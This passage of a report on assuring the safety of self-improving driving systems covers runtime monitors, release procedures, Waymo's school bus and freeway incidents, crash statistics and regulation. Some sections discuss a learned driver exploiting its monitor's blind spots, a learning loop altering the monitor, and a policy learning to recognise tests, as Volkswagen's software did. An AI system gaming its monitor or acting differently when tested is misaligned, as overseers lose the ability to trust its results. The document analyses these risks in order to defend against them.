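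These rules should be easier to inspect than Waymo's layer. But the guardrail software also includes perception based on a world model, so a readable rule could still be applied to a wrong description of the road. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls the checks on its Alpamayo driving model independent, and an assessor should ask NVIDIA the same questions about sensors, data, training and approval that they ask Waymo.

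Mobileye's system has three parts, called Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The Guardian checks the Primary's plan, and the Fallback takes over if the Guardian rejects it. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* says that at least two parts have to fail before the whole system does. This happens if the Guardian approves a bad plan from the Primary, or if it rejects a plan and the Fallback then does something dangerous. According to Mobileye's *AV Safety*, the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified its Level 4 safety approach in May 2026. An assessor should ask whether the certificate covers the software in a particular car.

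BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system, switches to a safe fallback path when the car violates two or more safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor channel (*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, 2025). If each of three channels misses one danger in 1,000 and gives a false alarm in one safe situation in 1,000, letting any one channel trigger braking raises false alarms to about 3 in 1,000. Requiring two channels to agree reduces both misses and false alarms to about 3 in a million. These figures hold only if the channels' errors are independent.

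### Learned monitors, and who may change them

It is hard to write a rule that interprets a police officer's hand signals, so learned monitors may be worth using even though they are difficult to inspect. However, they need to be compared with a simple method, because one did better than the learned alarm in Advani and colleagues' test. They also need to look far enough ahead, unlike REINS's check of new rules, which covers only one second.

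A reasonable compromise is to require a path to pass both the written limits and the learned monitor. The monitor could then reject a path that meets the limits, but could never approve one that violates them. An error in the monitor could still cause an unnecessary stop.

The learning loop should have no write access to the monitor's code, constants or perception network. The monitor should run on a separate processor, and every driving command should have to pass through it. If the monitor stops responding, the car should switch to its fallback. Any change to the monitor needs approval from a named person outside the driving team, and the developer should justify a looser limit with recordings made before the new driver existed. Otherwise, the developer may loosen the limit to fit whatever the new driver does.

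Engineers can test the monitor without waiting for the driver to make mistakes. They can feed it thousands of deliberately bad paths, including several ways of passing a stopped school bus, and count how many it approves. As with the takeover tests, if it approves none of 3,000 independent examples of one kind of bad path, that would support a miss rate below one in 1,000 for that kind. They should repeat the test with faulty sensor data, because a monitor that rejects bad paths when given a perfect list of objects may approve them when the list is wrong.

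### A limit that has saved pilots

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another plane shouted at the pilot to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

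Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the aircraft saved. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The manufacturer and the air force both have an interest in presenting the system well, but it is hard to explain how an unconscious pilot would have recovered without it.

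Its requirements rank preventing collisions last, after doing no harm and not interfering. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. It does not activate during landing or refuelling, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. In the 737 MAX, by contrast, one faulty sensor was enough to make the flight software push the nose down repeatedly.

The designers also tried to keep the system from acting too early. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers used the results to set a standard under which a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

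Auto GCAS Solves a simpler problem than a monitor in a car does. The ground does not move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and pulling up is usually safe, whereas braking a car can be dangerous if a lorry is close behind. The Auto GCAS record is good evidence for a narrow automatic limit with a simple response, but much weaker evidence for a layer designed to enforce every traffic law.

A human also needs some way to override a robotaxi's monitor. Otherwise, a bus with a jammed stop arm could hold the car indefinitely. But given what happened in Austin, an ordinary answer from a remote assistant should not be enough to release it. A supervisor could check live video and issue a logged release that applies only to that stop.

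### False alarms matter more as the driver improves

Suppose a learned driver proposes ten plans per million miles that would cause a crash, and the monitor blocks nearly all of them. Over the same distance, the monitor also brakes 100 times for no reason, and one of those stops makes the vehicle behind crash into the car. The monitor prevents about ten crashes and causes one.

Now suppose the learning loop makes the driver ten times better, so that it proposes one dangerous plan per million miles. Over that distance, the monitor still brakes 100 times for no reason. The monitor now prevents about one crash and causes one. These figures are invented, and the prevented crash might be much worse than the rear-end collision the monitor causes. Still, a developer cannot assume that the same monitor will keep helping as the driver improves.

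The monitor could be strict where stopping is nearly harmless, as at a school bus where the car is already stationary, and require stronger evidence before braking hard on a motorway. This would be better than making it less sensitive to everything. The developer should also compare every intervention with video and separately count the times the car braked for something that wasn't there.

### When the fallback is dangerous

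A monitor can reject a bad plan and replace it with a worse one. Pulling over was the wrong response for Cruise's car, and braking in the lane would be wrong on a railway crossing.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a design that lets the monitor choose among several ordinary planners before using the fallback. Several planners improve the chance that one will find a way around a hazard. In tests of hazardous scenarios, the two-channel version kept the car driving more often than the other two-channel designs. The three-channel version was also safer than all the two-channel systems.

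The design still depends on a capable fallback planner. If every option carries an immediate and unreasonable risk, the system stays with the fallback, even when another planner's path would expose people to less danger. Developers should test these situations directly, since a test in which the fallback has a clear road is not very informative.

More fallback manoeuvres mean more choices to verify. The F-16 uses one, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses from nine. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which separate monitors can require different responses at once. One solution is to deal with the most urgent danger first, even if that breaks a less important limit. For a car, people need to set that order in advance. For example, avoiding a child should come before staying in the lane, unless the car would swerve into another child.

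### A driver that leans on its monitor

Training with the monitor on can make the learned driver perform worse when the monitor is off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, then tested each with and without its monitor. The table gives the average success rates for one training algorithm and one type of monitor.

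| Docking task | Penalty for interventions in training | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The controllers did not always come to depend on the monitor. The pendulum controllers succeeded every time with or without it, and results for the same docking task varied with the random starting point. One successful training run is therefore weak evidence that the next version will not depend on its monitor.

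This can happen with the simplest training method. When the monitor intervenes, the training data pairs the action the learned driver proposed with the outcome of the action the monitor substituted. At the school bus, the driver might propose to go while the monitor holds the car until the bus leaves. Nobody gets hurt, so "go" looks like a good decision in the training data.

The monitor can also end up intervening most of the time. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), it intervened on 80.6% of steps. In normal use, a developer could mistake the monitor's competence for the learned controller's.

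Penalising interventions made dependence less likely in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, but it should be used carefully in a car. A driver that loses points whenever the monitor intervenes may learn to drive safely, but it may also learn which dangerous plans the monitor fails to detect. This risk is greater with a learned monitor than with a simple distance rule.

Hamilton and colleagues got their most consistently good results by training without the monitor and penalising actual safety violations. A developer can do this in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. The simulator can determine without the onboard monitor whether the car passed a stopped bus, so training does not reward the driver for exploiting that monitor's blind spots.

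Before approving a new driver, the developer should run it through the same simulated situations with the monitor on and off. Suppose that in 10,000 situations the old version makes 20 dangerous errors without the monitor and the new one makes 60, but each makes only one with it. The two versions look equally safe in normal use, but the developer should reject the new one because it relies on the monitor about three times as often.

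## Approve each new version, watch it on the road and withdraw it

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the trouble Waymo's cars had with school buses in autumn 2025 to the software release of August 20. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes wrongly determined that a car waiting at a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

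Neither piece of software was obviously dangerous by itself. A reviewer could have tested the new prediction method, found it more accurate than the old one and approved it. To find the fault, somebody had to test the whole system at a stopped bus.

### The release procedure

A developer can take every new version through the same eight steps, however small the change looks:

1. Describe the change. List everything that differs from the current version, including the critic, the simulator and the maps, and write down which driving behaviours should change.
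2. Run the tests. Use a fixed set that every earlier version has faced, and a second set that the driving team has never seen.
3. Check the simulator against track tests and road recordings of the situations that matter most.
4. Compare the new version's driving with the old version's in the same situations, and have people review the largest differences.
5. Update the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. Every claim that relied on the old version needs new evidence or a reason why the old evidence still applies.
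6. Release the version to a few cars, then to more.
7. Compare what happens on the road with the predictions made before release.
8. If a trigger set in advance occurs, restore the earlier version or restrict where the cars drive.

Engineers could have caught the August fault at the fourth step by replaying a few thousand recorded school bus stops through both versions and listing every stop where the new one set off earlier. This would have taken little effort, and they would not have needed to suspect the prediction method first.

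*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no single criterion that developers use to decide when they have tested enough. Participants mentioned certification scenarios, mileage targets, comparisons with human drivers and engineering judgement. One emphasised that it is hard to know how much road testing is needed to show that a system is mature.

### Waymo's release criteria

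Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the twelve criteria Waymo uses. Six concern the driving:

- predicted collision rates, compared with human rates
- avoiding collisions that other road users start
- obeying traffic law
- driving near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- handling situations that could cause severe injuries
- avoiding improper stops and strandings

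The other six mostly check whether the company has done its safety work, such as analysing hazards, defending against cyberattacks, resolving bugs and monitoring cars in service.

The traffic law criterion is most relevant to the August fault. It sets minimum scores for groups of scenarios and, for prioritised behaviours, targets such as a success rate per encounter. An assessor should ask Waymo whether stopping for school buses was a prioritised behaviour in August 2025 and, if so, what the new version scored.

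At Waymo, the owner of each evaluation method reports the results, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation cycle, which makes it harder to lower a target after seeing a disappointing result. When it approves a release, the board can limit how many miles the new version drives, which cities it drives in, and how quickly it spreads through the fleet.

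No criterion formally takes priority over the others, although single events have blocked releases. Waymo combines the results by qualitative judgement, and the paper does not include the numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. That is reasonable for a public standard, but until then an outsider can check whether Waymo followed its process but cannot tell if the targets were demanding enough. Waymo could give its targets to a regulator in confidence before each evaluation. Some failures, such as repeatedly passing a stopped school bus, should also block a release whatever the other scores.

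In its safety case, introduced in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo argues that this release process reliably produces acceptably safe versions. The August release went through the process and still had the fault. Waymo therefore needed to correct the software and also explain in the safety case why the tests had missed the fault.

### Tests the system cannot recognise

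In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

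Volkswagen's software did this by design, but a learning loop could produce something similar by accident if its tests look different from real traffic. For example, if a developer always tests with the same yellow bus on the same track, and trains each new version on the previous one's failures there, the policy may learn to wait for that bus in that place.

To check whether the driving policy could recognise a test, the developer can train a separate classifier to tell test recordings from ordinary driving. If the classifier does this easily, the policy might too. The developer should then make the tests more realistic and compare the car's behaviour in tests with its behaviour at similar places in service. Unannounced tests on public roads, with a real bus and a safety driver, are harder to recognise than any simulation.

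The more candidates a loop submits, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass by luck. If each bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The team running the loop should report how many candidates it tried, and somebody outside the team should keep the unseen tests. Once the loop has trained on a failure from one of those tests, that test should move to the fixed set and a new unseen test should replace it.

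### Checking the simulator

A simulator can be accurate for lane changes but wrong about school bus stop arms, so the developer has to validate it separately for each important situation. Suppose the new version never sets off early in 5,000 simulated school bus stops, but does so in three of 50 stops that engineers stage on a closed road with different lighting and distances. The simulator is missing something that affects how the car behaves at these stops.

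A clean result on the track would be much weaker evidence, because the real failure rate could still be as high as about 6% after 50 stops without a failure. The staged tests can show that the simulator is wrong, but they cannot confirm a very low failure rate.

The developer can also check a new version by comparing its first miles on the road with the simulator's predictions. Before the release, the developer records how often the simulator predicts hard braking and requests for remote assistance, and how long it predicts the cars will wait at stop signs. If the simulator predicts 12 hard stops per 1,000 miles and the first cars make 25, the developer should pause the release even if no car has crashed. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo adds monitoring during the initial rollout to check whether performance matches the predictions behind the approval.

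### How many miles are enough?

The 3/n limit for takeover tests also applies to miles driven. If fatal crashes happen at random, at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% limit:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

r = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

In the United States, crashes involving human drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. To show that a driving system is at least as safe by this measure, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo's fleet was driving in early 2026, this would take more than a year on the same software. A single death, even one that another driver caused, would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles.

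A version that Waymo replaced after four weeks would have driven 16 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 19 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate. The version is probably much safer than that, but its own driving record would be too short to show it.

More common events provide evidence sooner. In the areas where Waymo drives, the human benchmark is 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. If a new version drives 16 million miles with no such crash, the upper bound on its rate is 0.19 per million miles, just low enough to show that it beats the benchmark.

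It is much harder to show that a version is as safe as the one before it. Waymo's cars have had about 0.011 of these crashes per million miles. A new version that was five times worse would have a 41% chance of having no such crashes in four weeks. Crashes with any reported injury are more useful because they are more common. Waymo has 0.67 per million miles, or about 11 in four weeks. A version that doubled the rate would have about 21, and people would probably notice the increase.

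None of these counts would have revealed the school bus fault, because it caused no collisions. To detect that fault, the developer has to count encounters with stopped school buses and how many of them the car handled correctly.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed.

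The human figures come from police reports and state mileage data. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, excludes freeways and includes crashes regardless of fault. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day.

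IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from a research institute that US insurers fund, also found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the study covered 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, and that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

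IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available. It also criticised federal data collection. The study, *Rise of the machines*, warns that its method of classifying written crash reports is unsustainable as fleets grow.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's service has been safer than average human driving on city streets, but much weaker evidence about the next version. Waymo's comparison pools all its software releases because each one has too few miles to assess separately. Waymo also considers its mileage too low for a separate result on deaths.

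The pooled figures can still help with monitoring. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes are the most common type for Waymo's cars, so a change in their rate should show up soonest. They are also the type most likely to increase if an update makes the cars brake unnecessarily.

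### When old evidence still counts

Throwing away the record after every update would be wasteful, because nearly all of the old evidence about driving still applies if an update changes only the passenger screen. But very little of it applies automatically if the developer retrains the network that supplies the driving model, the critic and the simulator.

Waymo uses data from earlier versions that "remain behaviorally relevant", and its confidence in a prediction depends partly on how much has changed. A developer can make this more precise by replaying old drives through the new version and measuring how often it would do something materially different. Let q be the share of miles on which it does. Then:

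new crash rate = (1 − q) × rate where the driving is the same + q × rate where it differs

If a new version differs from the old one on only 1% of miles but is 100 times as dangerous there, its overall crash rate would be 1.99 times the old one's. A 99% match is therefore weak evidence of safety unless people also examine the other 1%. For those miles, the developer needs closed-loop simulation or track tests as well as replay.

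If a car has driven past stopped school buses, its repaired software should face a longer test than the original did. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety Critical Software*, showed that treating repaired software as completely new and repeating the original test is not always cautious enough. The failure is evidence that the software, or the process that produced it, is less reliable than people thought.

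### Releasing in stages and going back

A staged release limits how many people a bad version can affect, but it may not reveal a rare fault. Waymo finished the August release on the 20th and deployed it broadly in mid-September. Its monitoring identified the first known event on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on too early.

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, as saying that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If they handled 2,000 a week, the 12 citations that the recall report links to the fault over about eight weeks would amount to about one in every 1,300 encounters. The real rate of offences was probably higher, because not every offence leads to a citation.

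At that rate, a first stage with 5% of the fleet would meet 100 stopped buses a week and produce about one cited offence every 13 weeks. In simulation, 3,900 independent encounters would give a 95% chance of at least one failure, provided the simulator reproduced the fault. Rare situations therefore need targeted tests before release, because they take too long to occur in a small fleet.

Waymo took 56 days from the first known event to finish correcting the fleet:

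| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 22 | First known event |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in cars passing school buses and identify the cause |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a correction |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs it in stages |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo submits the recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles |

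NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about 2 million miles a week in October, so the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in those 56 days. The recall report describes a new correction but does not mention restoring the release from before August 20, which did not show the fault. There may have been good reasons not to restore it, such as other faults or incompatibility with newer maps. Before each release, a developer should check whether the old version still works by installing it on a few updated cars and driving them.

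Restricting the service would have been faster. On November 20, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on or off buses. Waymo refused, according to the district's account in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to.

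Waymo had finished installing the correction three days before the district's letter and presumably thought the problem was solved. But a pause of a few hours on school days would have needed no new software and would have protected children while people checked that the correction worked. A pause like this should be the default when a fault occurs only at predictable times and places.

### Two repairs that did not hold

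Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin by December 1, after the correction, and committed at least four violations between the update and late January. The best documented violation was on January 12, 2026. According to the NTSB, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The car drove past the stopped bus, as did five other vehicles.

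The August fault made the software misjudge whether it was blocking the bus. In January, the software stopped the car and sent a sensible question to a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Correcting the prediction method could not have prevented that mistake. The questions sent to assistants, the video they see and their training can all change how the car drives, so they need version numbers and tests too.

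NHTSA had already taken this broader view. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it defined the system as including related software, hardware and data "on or off the vehicle". It asked Waymo for the following, among other things:

- the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered
- the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed
- every relevant change since March 2020, with the versions before and after it
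- whether Waymo had withdrawn the earlier version
- the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users during each incident
- a brief explanation of each decision that led to a collision or possible violation

This is a good model for other regulators. The last request is the hardest to meet for a learned system. To meet it, the developer has to keep a working copy of every released version, so that engineers can replay the scene on the version that was driving.

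In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but citations depend on cameras and police, and schools close for the summer. The share of school bus encounters in which a car broke the law would be much better evidence.

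A similar pattern occurred in freeway construction zones. After incidents in April and May 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software could let them enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed, according to NHTSA. Waymo later resumed freeway rides. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

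California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11 after new incidents in construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already taken corrective action for earlier incidents. The state will review evidence of further corrections before lifting the restriction. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in every market.

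California acted within six days, much faster than a recall, and let the cars keep operating where the fault did not arise. Both cases also show why the developer should not be the only one to decide whether a repair has worked. Before lifting a restriction, the regulator should choose some of the test scenes itself and keep them secret until the test.

### What the law requires

NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a media report. Its standing order requires companies to report crashes, including minor ones, but doesn't cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything. Reporting rules based on crashes will miss many early signs that an update has gone wrong.

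The table compares the main rules as of late 2026.

| Rules | Status | Before a release | Once cars are on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and a matching global technical regulation | Adopted in June 2026 | Safety case, audited safety management and credible testing | Data recorder and reports of serious occurrences |
| UN Regulation 156, on software updates | In force since 2021 | The manufacturer checks whether an update affects the vehicle's approval and, if so, seeks an extension | Records of updates and of approved software versions |
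| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | Approval of the automated driving system | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law since May 2024, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 | Authorisation by the government | Official investigations and powers to suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| US federal rules | In force | No general approval before release | Crash reports and recalls |
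| China's rules on vehicle software updates | In force | Filing with the government, and approval for updates to automated driving at Level 3 or above | Defect investigations and recalls |

The new UN rules are the most important change. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and must validate any virtual testing environment they rely on. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts put more weight on safety management, the safety case and in-service reports than on pass-or-fail tests. This suits systems that change often, because developers soon start training them to pass a fixed test. The approach also depends heavily on whether the authority has people who can challenge a safety case.

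The reporting duty covers "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Authorities should interpret this to include serious traffic violations that don't cause a collision. The regulation also requires a recorder for safety-relevant data. For a learning system, the recorder should store the exact software and memory versions, the driver's proposed path, any change the runtime monitor made, and every question to a remote assistant with its answer. Investigators needed the remote assistant's questions and answers to understand the pass in January.

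ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July as the expected date for the rules to enter into force. But countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation of this type, so a manufacturer should confirm the date with its approval authority. The global technical regulation is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and takes effect there only if the government writes it into national rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global technical regulation does not set a single performance threshold.

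The EU and the UK use human driving as a baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the EU regulation ties its risk criteria to the conditions each system is built for. The regulation's indicative limit is one death per 10 million hours. Showing this directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or 600 million miles at an average of 20 miles an hour, so approval has to rest mainly on other evidence. The UK Act sets the standard at careful and competent human drivers, a higher bar than the average driver. Later regulations will provide much of the detail on updates and data.

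In the United States, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. That would be much better than relying mostly on crash reports and recalls, especially if NHTSA could examine the case before a release. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it would have to be reintroduced.

None of these rules appears to explicitly ban learning after approval. The UN and Chinese update rules restrict it indirectly, because a car whose driving software has changed no longer matches the version on file. It is less clear how they would treat a stored memory like those in REINS and EvoAD, because a manufacturer might call it data rather than software. In May 2026, a UN working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs still listed "system updates and thresholds" among the topics to address.

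The EU's AI Act addresses continued learning more directly. A high-risk system can keep learning without a new assessment if the provider defined the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. The Act also requires that people can effectively oversee these systems. But most of it does not apply directly to approved road vehicles. The European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

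Regulators could close the gap by defining an update as any change that can alter how the car drives, whether in the code, weights, map or stored memory. A developer could then agree in advance on a narrow range of automatic changes, such as a larger following distance, with tests at both ends of the range. Any change outside that range would wait for the next approved version.
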